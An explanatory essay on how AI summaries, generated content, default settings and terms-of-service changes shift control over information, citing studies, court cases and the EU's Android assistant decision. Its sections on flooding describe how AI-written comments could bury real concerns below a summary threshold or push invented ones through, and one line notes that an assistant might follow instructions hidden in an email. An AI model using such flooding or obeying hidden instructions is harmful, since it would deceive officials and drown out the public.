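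### What readers miss if they stop at the summary

Readers who don't click through have to trust that the summary is accurate. Xu and colleagues tested the accuracy of Google's summaries in March and April 2026 by running 55,393 trending searches and splitting the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. They then used a language model to compare each claim with the pages its summary cited.

| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
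|---|---|
| Direct support for the claim | 84.6% |
| Support in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% |
| Information that contradicted the claim | 2.7% |
| Nothing on the point | 7.0% |

About 11 per cent of claims therefore lacked proper support, though a claim missing from the cited pages may still be true. The researchers left out sources on social media and could read only the visible part of articles behind paywalls. The checking seems sound, since human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

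Measuring what a summary leaves out is much harder, because nobody has a list of everything it should have included. Journalists came closer in a 2025 study by public broadcasters, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by judging whether answers about the news gave enough context as well as whether they were accurate. They reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, one of the broadcasters involved, reports that 45 per cent had at least one significant problem, 31 per cent had serious problems with sources, and 20 per cent had major factual errors. The 45 per cent figure combines very different faults, and the models are now old.

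Chatbots did better in a newer test. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that they mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results, which people see without asking for them, were less reliable than the chatbots.

Google also decides which subjects get a summary. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, an overview appeared for 13.7 per cent of all searches, 7.5 per cent of those about politics and 26.6 per cent of those about health. (The overall rate is far below the 42 per cent in the experiment, probably because half of the trending searches were about sport and few were phrased as questions.) Caution about politics is defensible, and Google says in general terms that it holds back on sensitive topics. But it does not publish its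 criteria, so outsiders can only infer them from thousands of searches.

The choice of sources is similarly hidden. Nearly 30 per cent of the sites that overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. The cited sites were more credible on average, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier study with a cruder measure of credibility found the reverse.

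### Flooding and distraction

A government that wants to hide a scandal can delete posts about it, but people notice deletions and sometimes resent them. It can also publish so much other material that few people come across news of the scandal. The political scientist Margaret Roberts calls this flooding.

Suppose a site has 1,000 posts, 50 of them about a protest, and someone reads 20 posts at random. The chance of seeing at least one about the protest is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the government adds 4,000 posts about a sports victory without deleting any, the protest's share falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the chance of seeing a post about it falls to 18 per cent. A ranking system could weaken the effect by filtering out the new posts, or strengthen it by promoting them.

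The best evidence of a government steering public attention comes from China. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, not Engaged Argument* (2017), by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, draws on leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in the south-east. The emails contained nearly 44,000 posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary citizens. The workers hardly ever argued with the government's critics, although observers had long assumed that they did. Most of the posts praised China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime, and they came in bursts, including one after riots in Xinjiang in 2013.

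King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide. They extrapolated that number from a single district, so it is much less certain than their finding about the posts' content. They also inferred the posts' purpose from what the workers wrote and when, and did not measure whether readers were distracted. Still, changing the subject makes sense as a strategy, because arguing about a grievance keeps people thinking about it.

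Generative AI removes most of the cost of writing. At 100 tokens a post and $1 per million tokens, a model could produce 448 million posts for about $45,000. Each post could also be worded differently, which would make the campaign harder to detect, because investigators often catch fake campaigns by finding the same sentences under many names. The operator would still need an audience and accounts that platforms don't shut down. A government with thousands of employees already has people to run those accounts, so generative AI may help small groups more than it helps Beijing.

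Fake messages can also flood officials. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked in 2017 about repealing its net neutrality rules, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Producing them took no generative AI, and much of the text was crude. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who later tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done, but someone else might not have.

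In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) say it is legitimate to fear that artificial voices will drown out real people. An agency that receives a million plausible letters cannot read them all, so it has a strong reason to let software read them.

### How AI sorts what citizens send

The software usually removes duplicates, proposes a list of themes, assigns each submission to one or more of them, counts the results and drafts a summary. Information can disappear at every stage, even when the software works well. If a farmer opposes a reservoir because test drilling has dried up a well, the software may record the letter only as "opposes the reservoir", and the official never learns about the well.

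The UK government has published one of the few direct comparisons between AI and human readers. In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult, a tool built by the UK government, on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The AI proposed themes, officials checked and refined them, and the AI then sorted the responses by theme. Because this was the tool's first live use, officials also read every response. According to the UK government, the AI and the officials agreed most of the time, and their disagreements made a negligible difference to how the themes ranked.

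That is good evidence that the tool can identify what most people are saying, but weaker evidence that it catches rare concerns. It could miss every theme that only three people raised without changing the order of the top ten, and comparing how responses were sorted cannot reveal a theme that never made the list. The government that made the announcement also built the tool and hoped to save about £20 million a year with it, which is a reason to want an outside test.

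Legislatures have moved quickly too. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the French government built a model to help parliament deal with amendments. By the end of 2024, 20 per cent of staff in US state legislatures said they used AI, and another 40 per cent were considering it. These figures cover every kind of use, from drafting speeches to sorting mail, and do not measure how often constituents' letters go unread.

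### A concern that 200 people raise

Suppose that 100,000 people respond to a consultation on a new railway timetable. Among them, 200 point out that patients would lose the only morning train to a dialysis clinic. If staff read 500 responses at random, the chance that they meet this concern at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

Suppose that an AI system reads all 100,000 responses and sorts every one correctly, but its summary drops any theme that appears in fewer than 1 per cent of them. That cut-off is 1,000 responses, so the summary leaves out the clinic. Whoever chose the cut-off, perhaps a contractor who wanted the summary to fit on two pages, has decided that the minister will not hear about the patients.

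Lowering the threshold to 0.1 per cent would ensure that the clinic always appeared, but it might be item 140 on a list that the minister stops reading at item 20. Counting is a sensible way to find out how many people prefer an earlier train, but it is a poor guide to importance when the question is whether a plan will hurt someone. One engineer's letter about a cracked bridge deserves attention even if nobody else mentions it.

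Thresholds also make flooding more effective. If 1,500 of the 100,000 responses raise a concern, it clears the 1 per cent cut-off. If an opponent then submits another 100,000 AI-written responses about other things, the concern's share falls to 0.75 per cent and it drops out of the summary. Flooding also affects staff who read responses at random, but less abruptly: their chance of reading about the clinic would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. Anyone who knows the threshold could also get an invented concern to the minister by submitting a little over 1,000 fabricated letters.

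### The Chancellor Trap

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) generalizes this kind of example into a theory of how officials lose control. They keep the formal right to decide, but practical power moves to whoever prepares the record they base their decisions on. This can happen without anyone rebelling or lying, as long as checking the record takes more effort than accepting it.

Niu takes the idea from the history of imperial China. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which papers the emperor saw first. Even an accurate report of famine could not affect his decision to approve a campaign if it reached him afterward.

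The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all power for himself, which left him with more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries began attaching a slip to each document with a proposed reply. The emperor could reject the proposal and write his own answer in red ink, but that meant working through the matter from the beginning. Approving the proposal took only a moment, so the secretaries' drafts usually became policy.

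AI systems can both select what an official reads and draft the official's decision. When an official asks a question, a typical system scores a large collection of documents by their similarity to the question and passes only the top few to a language model. The official reads a fluent answer and never learns what the other documents contained. If the system also drafts the decision, the official has little reason to start over. Officials who follow the system can blame the software for a mistake, but they take all the blame if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong.

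Niu gives two cases from modern government, neither involving a language model. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Case officers could in theory review each file, but in practice flagged families went straight into rigid debt collection. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts automatically and made welfare recipients prove they did not owe the money. In both countries the harm built up for years before a public inquiry. Harsh rules and weak rights of appeal deserve much of the blame and could have done similar damage with human clerks, but the software let officials apply those rules to far more people before anyone senior had to look.

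Niu also ran a small statistical test on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. A 0.1 rise in a country's score for online public services, on an index from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance that a database of AI failures contained any incident from that country in the following year. This estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second method gave a significant result but could include only six of the countries.

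This evidence is weak. Niu concedes that well-run governments may simply have fewer failures, since a bureaucracy that solves its problems leaves the same public record as one that hides them. The database also relies on news coverage and includes the failures of private companies, which have little to do with a ministry's website. The argument rests mostly on the historical and administrative cases.

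### A right to see what was left out

Most proposals for transparency would let people check the sources that an AI system used. Niu wants a right to audit "negative provenance" as well, meaning the material that the system left out. For each important decision, the system would keep a file that separates:

- documents that the model received
- documents that the system found but then excluded, each with a reason such as "duplicate", "too old" or "wrong jurisdiction"
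- passages that it cut because they were too long

Reviewers would not need access to the model's internals. They would not always need the excluded documents, because dates, subjects and reasons might be enough to reveal a pattern, such as a legal research tool routinely dropping rulings against the government. Niu would add a written case against each recommendation and delays before high-stakes approvals, during which the official has to inspect the evidence.

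The railway example shows how efficient such an audit could be. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 responses raised only themes that the summary dropped, including all 200 about the clinic. The clinic then accounts for 4 per cent of the excluded pile instead of 0.2 per cent of the whole. A reviewer who read 75 excluded responses at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it:

1 − (1 − 0.04)⁷⁵ ≈ 0.95

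Reading from the full set, the reviewer would need about 1,500 responses for the same chance.

The audit has two weaknesses. The file contains only documents that the system found and rejected, so if a search missed everything in Gaelic, the file would not show it. An official who has no time to check the summary may also have no time to check the exclusions, which is Simon's problem again. The right would be more useful to people outside the office, such as journalists, opposition parties and the patients themselves.

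### What human readers leave out

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that the old system was never complete. Staff who read 500 of the 100,000 responses have a 37 per cent chance of missing the clinic altogether. They also get tired, skip bad handwriting and favour letters that sound like their own, and nobody logs what they skip. Staff also struggle to spot fabricated mail. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent emails to thousands of US state legislators, and those written by a language model got replies almost as often as those written by people.

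AI can also let officials hear from people who would otherwise go unheard, by reading and translating every submission and picking out the one letter that mentions a cracked bridge. An essay on Schneier on Security cites Make.org, which runs large online consultations on subjects such as European defence, and Comhairle, a set of public discussion tools that the Scottish Parliament is helping to fund. In Japan, the legislator Takahiro Anno and his party, Team Mirai, have built their own AI tools for talking with voters. The essay does not measure whether any of this changed a decision. It argues that legislators can hear more constituents through tools they direct, but hand power to party leaders or interest groups when they rely on systems those groups run.

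Human omissions have the advantage of differing from office to office. If three offices each read their own random 500 responses, the chance that all three miss the clinic is 0.37³, or about 5 per cent. If all three use the same tool with the same 1 per cent threshold, they all miss it every time. An office could avoid this with little extra work by publishing the full list of themes and the number of responses behind each, since the AI has already sorted everything. The minister might still read only the first page, but the 200 people who wrote about the clinic could see that the government had counted their responses and left them out of the summary.

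## Why default settings hold

Perhaps nobody chose the 1 per cent threshold in the railway example, and the staff left the software's original setting alone. A default is the setting that applies when a person makes no choice. Defaults determine which search engine answers a query typed into a browser, which assistant responds when someone holds down a phone's home button, and sometimes whether a company may train its models on a user's chats. Defaults are a form of soft control because people can change them, but many people never do.

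### Four reasons for staying

Some people keep a default because it is what they would have picked anyway. For everyone else, there are at least four possible reasons.

The most obvious reason people keep default settings is the effort of switching. A user has to find the right setting, learn a new layout and perhaps move saved data. Inattention is a different reason, because an inattentive person never considers whether switching is worth the effort. Someone might keep a poor search engine for years even though changing it would take ten seconds.

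Some people do compare the default with the alternative, but keep the default because they think the alternative is worse than it is. The default helps this mistake persist, since people who keep it never use the product that would correct their belief.

People may also read a default as advice, assuming that the phone's maker picked the best assistant. That assumption is reasonable if the maker chose with users in mind, but misleading if it sold the position to the highest bidder. Researchers could measure this effect by telling half of a group of users about the payment and seeing whether they switched more often than the rest.

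Each reason calls for a different remedy. A one-tap switch makes switching easier but doesn't help people who never think of it. A prompt gets their attention but doesn't change their beliefs. Correcting a mistaken belief requires experience or good information, and people need disclosure to judge how good the advice is.

### A simple model

Suppose that each month a user reconsiders the default with probability p, and switches if the alternative is worth more to them than the cost of switching. Let s be the share of users for whom it is. After n months, the share of all users still on the default is:

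share = (1 − s) + s(1 − p)ⁿ

The first term covers people who would stay even after thinking about it. The second covers people who would switch but have not yet thought about it. If p is 5 per cent, then 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, so 54 per cent of those who would prefer to switch are still on the default after a year. If half of all users would prefer to switch, the total is:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.77

An operator could point to the 77 per cent as proof of its product's popularity, although only 50 per cent prefer it.

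In this version, the default's share falls to 65 per cent after two years and 52 per cent after five. The default lasts longer if some people never reconsider, or if each new phone restores the original setting.

Mistaken beliefs about the alternative can keep users on the default. Suppose that half of all users would prefer the alternative if they knew it well, but only a tenth believe they would. If 54 per cent of that tenth have not switched after a year, about 95 per cent of all users are still on the default (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.54). A regulator might require a choice screen, which lists the options and makes everyone pick one. The screen would cut the default's share only to 90 per cent, whereas the share would fall to 50 per cent at once if users' beliefs were accurate.

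### Paying people to use Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested these explanations in a field experiment. In spring 2024 they recruited Americans who used Google or Microsoft's Bing on a desktop or laptop computer. For two months, a browser extension recorded which search engine the participants used. The final sample had 1,461 people, about 96 per cent of whom started on Google.

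The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups. The forced-choice group had to choose a default search engine and received instructions for setting it. The paid-trial group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for 14 days, and then made the same free choice. The changed-default group could earn $10 by switching their default to Bing for two days, and then heard nothing more about it. A control group learned how to change their bookmarks.

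| Group | Bing's share of searches by the end |
|---|---|
| Control | 1% |
| Forced choice | 2.5% |
| Paid trial, then a free choice | 22% |
| Changed default | 40% |

These shares cover everyone in each group, including people who turned down the money.

When users had to choose a search engine, only 1.2 per cent of Google users switched to Bing, while 14 per cent of Bing users switched to Google.

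In the paid trial, 58 per cent of Google users switched to Bing for $10. When the payments ended and they could choose freely, 33 per cent of those who had switched kept Bing. A payment of $1 gave Bing 31 per cent of searches during the trial, but $25 raised that only to 74 per cent. Many people hardly cared which search engine they used, while others would not give up Google for two weeks for $25.

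In the changed-default group, 81 per cent took the $10. Bing's share of their searches fell from 100 per cent to 66 per cent after a week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. When the researchers asked people still using Bing why they had stayed, 42 per cent said that they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38 per cent said they preferred it.

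### Why a choice screen did little and a changed default did much

The forced-choice and paid-trial groups both ended with a free choice, but only the second had spent time with Bing, so experience seems to explain most of the gap between 2.5 and 22 per cent. After the $10 trial, participants rated Bing's quality higher, which closed about a third of its gap with Google. Of those who stayed with Bing, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got used to it. Correcting a mistaken view of a product is slightly different from getting used to it, but both require using it.

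Inattention probably explains much of the remaining gap, between 22 and 40 per cent. People in the paid trial got a reminder to choose, unlike those with the changed default. The comparison is rough because the two groups received different offers and used Bing for different lengths of time.

A choice screen addresses inattention and the effort of switching, but very few Google users were staying for those reasons. Most thought they preferred Google, so they picked it again. Changing the default to Bing made them use it first, which improved some people's opinion of it. Others stayed with Bing because they never got round to switching back.

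Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to the results. They estimated that the cost of switching is less than a cent and that 34 per cent of users never think about the choice. They used the model to simulate several changes to the US desktop market, in which Bing starts with a share of about 11 per cent.

| Simulated change | Change in Bing's share, in percentage points | Gain or loss per user per year |
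|---|---|---|
| Remove all frictions and mistaken beliefs | +13 | +$5.92 |
| Choice screen in Chrome | +1.3 | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | +39 | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | +15 | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 0 | +$0.01 |

Even without frictions, Bing's share would reach only 24 per cent, so most people's preference for Google appears to be real. Making Bing the default everywhere would switch far more people, but many of them would be inattentive users who strongly prefer Google and would be stuck with Bing. The delayed choice screen avoids most of that harm by letting people try Bing and then asking them to choose.

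The simulations also show how much a measure of power depends on the comparison. In the model, 98.7 per cent of Chrome users choose Google when it is the default, and 97.3 per cent choose it when they face a choice screen. Dahl's formula subtracts the second share from the first, so the default gives Google a power of only about 0.01. If Bing were the default instead, Google's share in Chrome would fall to 54.2 per cent, and the difference would be about 0.45. The second figure better describes what a company buys when it pays to be the default, because it also keeps rivals from holding that position.

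Defaults would matter less if people left as soon as a product got worse. To test whether they do, the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for some people in the paid trial. Those people rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true loss could have been as high as 9 points. An operator with a secure default may therefore be able to let its results get somewhat worse, or tilt them somewhat, before many users leave. The experiment did not test a political tilt, which could annoy people more than a badly ordered page.

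The study covered only computers, and switching may be harder on phones. Participants came from a paid survey panel, so they may respond more to small payments than other people do. The estimate for data sharing is the most speculative, because it required strong assumptions about how additional searches improve results. Three members of the research team had worked at Microsoft's research division, and one had been a litigation consultant for Google.

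### The dispute over nudges

Changing a default is one kind of nudge, as are sending reminders and simplifying information. Nudges change how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would be large for such cheap interventions.

Publication bias could have inflated that average. Suppose 100 teams test a nudge that does nothing. A few will find an improvement by chance, and if journals publish mainly those results, readers will see mostly successes. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied a statistical correction to the same data, and the average fell to 0.04. The corrected effect was zero for nudges that provide information and 0.01 for nudges that help people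 act on their intentions. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, it was 0.12, with a 95 per cent range from zero to 0.43. Maier and colleagues called the evidence on that group undecided.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes a second reanalysis that put the average effect at −0.01, and objects that the corrections in both reanalyses assume the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero implies that about as many nudges backfire as work, but 91 per cent of the published estimates were positive. Under that assumption, researchers must have left a great many failures unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little, while a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

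Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60, using a method that looks only at positive results. The estimate is evidence that some nudges work, but it is a weaker guide to what a new nudge will do because it leaves out those that failed or backfired.

The blog Data Colada raised a more basic objection, that the average of such different studies is meaningless. One of the studies found that cafeteria customers ate more when served larger portions. The reported effect was very large, at 3.08 standard deviations, partly because so many customers finished the plate that their scores barely differed. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, by the team behind the first correction, agrees that the variety among studies is an important issue.

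So neither 0.43 nor 0.04 is much of a guide to the effect of defaults. The second reanalysis excluded defaults from its warning against expecting large, consistent effects from nudges. The Bing experiment is better evidence about software, because it measured what people actually used and the researchers registered their main analyses in advance. It also shows that the size of the effect depends on why people stay with their current option.

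### How the default assistant differs from the default search engine

AI assistants reach phones through the same kinds of deals that spread search engines. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion on Google for how it promoted its search engine and Chrome browser. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to preinstall both. To preinstall the store and the search app, they also had to agree not to sell devices running unapproved versions of Android. The court accepted that users have a "status quo bias" toward preinstalled apps and that Google had not shown quality or preference alone explained users' behaviour.

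Other contracts gave phone makers and mobile networks a share of Google's advertising revenue if they did not preinstall a rival search engine. A lower court had annulled the finding against some of these deals, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that judges could still consider them as background. Google spends $26 billion a year on default positions in browsers and on Android devices, according to a US court figure cited by Allcott and colleagues. It has also begun paying to have its AI assistant, Gemini, preinstalled. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president, testified in April 2025 that the company was paying Samsung to do this.

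Replacing a default search engine mostly takes a single visit to the settings page, but using an assistant other than the default can take extra time at every use. Gemini can respond to a wake word, a spoken phrase such as "Hey Google" that the phone listens for even when its screen is off. Finding and opening a rival might take five seconds longer, which adds up to 25 minutes a month for someone who uses it ten times a day.

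Assistants that users install themselves also cannot use many of the functions that let Gemini read the screen, suggest actions or work inside other apps, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Gemini can, for example, open a food delivery app in the background, find the usual order and fill in the address. A person who keeps Gemini for that reason is choosing sensibly, because it is the better assistant on that phone. Even a well-designed choice screen would not remove this advantage. The advantage also gives the operator a stronger hold on users than better answers would, because rivals cannot match it without the operator's permission.

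Mistaken beliefs may matter less for assistants than for search engines. Many phone owners have already tried ChatGPT, whereas most of the Google users in the experiment had little recent experience with Bing. But those phone owners may have used ChatGPT only to answer questions, and nobody can learn how well it would run their phone while Android doesn't let it.

### The EU's decision on Android

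On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. The decision applies the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets rules for the largest platforms. About 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU have Android devices.

The order covers 11 features, which the European Commission sorts into four groups. Invocation features let a user call up an assistant with a wake word or a long press on the home button. Context features let the assistant use what is on the screen, readings from the phone's sensors and data stored by apps. Action features let it send a message, change a setting or carry out a task in another app. Resource features let it run in the background and use AI models stored on the phone.

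Google must provide these features free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers, and the versions rivals get must work as well as its own. When Google adds to a feature for Gemini, rivals must get the addition at the same time. Google also cannot limit access to the default assistant, so someone could keep Gemini as the default and still have another assistant book their taxis.

| Deadline | What Google must do |
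|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | Publish draft terms for certifying rival assistants |
| May 1, 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| August 1, 2027 | Open the features in Android 18, by this date at the latest |
| August 1, 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19 |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, gives August 2028 as the date for all wake-word detection, but the Commission's own text applies that date only to using several wake words at once. Users should therefore be able to call up one preferred rival assistant by voice a year earlier. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says users will begin to benefit in July 2027.

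*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, judged the draft measures well targeted because they covered the access points that determine whether an assistant can work properly on Android. Wolters Kluwer is more critical of the final version. Google may now require rivals to obtain a certificate before they can use five of the features, including automated control of other apps and access to those apps' stored data. These features matter most to an assistant that acts for its user.

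Both Google and independent bodies can issue certificates, and each applicant must receive an answer within four weeks. But Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Some criteria are also vague. For instance, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for a regulator to check than whether a software command works. Google will also publish fewer progress reports than the draft required, which makes it harder for competitors to notice problems and complain.

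The decision still lets phone makers preinstall the apps they like, choose the default and charge for that position. So it addresses rivals' practical disadvantages but does not make anyone try their products. The Commission has treated WhatsApp's exclusion of rival chatbots as a separate matter.

### Google's objections and court challenge

Google argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google also says the European Commission's orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users.

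The security concern is serious, because an assistant that can read a screen and act in other apps could do a lot of damage if its maker were careless or dishonest. Even an assistant from an honest maker might follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in an email. But Gemini carries some of the same risks, so they are a better reason to test every assistant strictly than to reserve the features for one. Under the decision, users must consent before an assistant gets access, and Google may suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm. Google would, however, be judging the security of its own competitors. A certifier that Google did not appoint would reduce that conflict of interest without lowering the standard.

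Google's warning of "irreversible harm" concerns a different order. On the same day in July, the Commission told Google to start sharing anonymised search data in January 2027 with rival search engines and with chatbots that offer search. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports that Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, used the phrase about people's searches on medical and relationship problems. If the simulations by Allcott and colleagues are right, sharing data would do little for competition by itself, because few Google users would use Bing and notice that it had improved. That estimate covers Bing on American computers, but a small European search engine or a chatbot might gain more.

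Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on September 28, 2026, to annul all or part of the Android decision, according to Digital Policy Alert (Case T-639/26). Under EU law, a challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, so Google has to keep preparing for the 2027 deadlines unless a judge orders otherwise.

### The US remedies

The American case against Google has focused on contracts rather than phone functions. In 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini. Google can no longer require a phone company to take one of these products to get another or to license its app store, and it cannot stop the phone company from offering a rival alongside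 them. Google can pay for default placement, but the payments can commit a partner for only one year at a time.

But Mehta allowed the payments to continue and did not require choice screens. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department did so in February.

The one-year limit gives rivals a regular chance to bid for the default, though they would have to outbid Google, which earns far more from each search. Phone makers can also now install a second assistant while still selling Google the main position. If the experiment with Bing is a guide, that will change little for people who never open the second assistant.

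## How changes to terms of service shift control

A provider controls its product's default settings, and it can usually also change, on its own, the terms of service that users agreed to as the contract for using the product. Someone who has switched off every setting they dislike still depends on those terms, which determine what the settings do and whether they continue to exist.

### From a clause to a new rule

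A change of terms usually happens in four steps:

1. New users accept a clause that lets the operator change the terms later.
2. The operator writes new terms and announces them by email, in a pop-up, or just by putting a new date at the top of a web page.
3. Anyone who keeps using the product after a certain date counts as having agreed.
4. From that date, the new rule applies to everyone at once.

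Under Meta's terms for businesses that take payments through its apps, continued use of the payment features counts as acceptance of any update. A business that disagrees has to stop using them.

Users of an online service can rarely keep the old terms when the operator changes them, because the operator runs one version for everybody. Their only choice is to accept the new terms or leave, so the operator can demand more when leaving is hard. By contrast, a landlord who wants a tenant to give up a parking space has to persuade the tenant or wait for the lease to end.

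### How many people read the terms

Treating continued use as consent makes sense only if people know what has changed. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

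In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people read terms of service by inviting 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Ninety-three per cent agreed to the terms, and 98 per cent missed the clauses that the researchers had planted, one of which demanded the user's first-born child as payment.

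Some economists have argued that a few people who read the terms carefully can protect everyone else, because a company would not want to lose those readers' business. Bakos and colleagues found too few readers for this to work in the software market. But one reader can still make a difference by telling other people, as journalists and campaigners often do.

### What the law allows

American courts generally enforce new terms if the company gave reasonable notice and the customer then kept using the service, but they have refused when the notice was poor. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company added new charges and a clause that sent disputes to private arbitration, but only posted the new contract on its website. Joe Douglas used the service for four more years without seeing it. A federal appeals court held that he was not bound, because customers have no duty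 to keep checking a contract for changes.

A company can also lose in court if it reserves too much freedom to change its terms. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce the video rental chain's arbitration clause. It called the clause "illusory" because Blockbuster could change it at any time, even for disputes that had already begun.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act when a company breaks a promise about data it already holds. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' information. The company then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. It settled the case. In February 2024 the agency's staff warned that quietly rewriting terms to allow AI training on people's data could be unfair or deceptive.

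EU law requires more than notice. A clause that lets a company change a consumer contract without a valid reason stated in the contract may be void under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms. A 2019 directive on digital products usually lets consumers end the contract free of charge within 30 days if a change leaves them noticeably worse off. National courts can go further, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice did in 2021 when it struck down a bank's clause that counted two months of silence as agreement to almost any change.

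Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, silence does not count as consent. But a company may be able to use personal data without consent by claiming a "legitimate interest" in it. The company has to weigh that interest against the interests of the people concerned, who can object. This lets it start with everyone's data and leave each person to refuse, rather than asking first.

### Training and advertising on people's data

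Three changes from 2025 show how much the terms of refusal can differ.

| Change | Notice | If the user did nothing | How to refuse | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trains on consumers' chats | 6 weeks | Switch set to allow it | Turn off the switch | None, but a later deadline |
| Meta trains on Europeans' public posts | 6 weeks | Meta used the posts | Submit an objection form | Paused for almost a year, then resumed |
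| Meta uses AI chats to choose ads | 10 weeks | Meta used the chats | Stop using Meta AI | None at launch |

Anthropic had previously promised not to train on consumers' chats by default. On August 28, 2025, it announced that users of the free and paid consumer versions of Claude would have to choose whether to allow such training by September 28, a deadline later extended to October 8. A pop-up showed a prominent button for accepting the new terms and, below it, a smaller switch for allowing training that was already on. People who left it on also let Anthropic keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Refusing took one tap and carried no penalty. People could also change the setting later, but this would not remove their chats from models already trained.

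Meta told Europeans in 2024 that it would train AI on their public posts. It paused the plan that June, after complaints from the privacy group noyb and a request from Ireland's data protection regulator. In April 2025 it announced a revised plan that covered adults' public posts and comments and their questions to Meta AI, but not private messages between friends. A German consumer association asked a court in Cologne to block the plan, but the court refused on May 23, and training began four days later. People could use a form to object to the use of their own posts, but this could not reliably keep out a photograph of them that a friend had posted.

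The third change gave users the least choice. On December 16, 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to select their ads and other content, so a conversation about hiking might lead to ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to choose ads. At launch the change did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, which suggests that the law constrained Meta more than technical difficulty did.

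Protest worked much faster against WeTransfer, a file-sending service popular with artists and photographers. In July 2025 users noticed that new terms, due to take effect on August 8, would let the company use their files to improve machine learning models. WeTransfer said the wording was meant to cover software for spotting harmful content, and that it did not train AI on customers' files. It removed the wording within days.

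### How Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp

Consumer law mostly does not protect companies that build products on someone else's platform, and a change in the terms can cut them off from all their users there. This happened in October 2025 to the companies that offered AI assistants on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, which has about 3 billion users.

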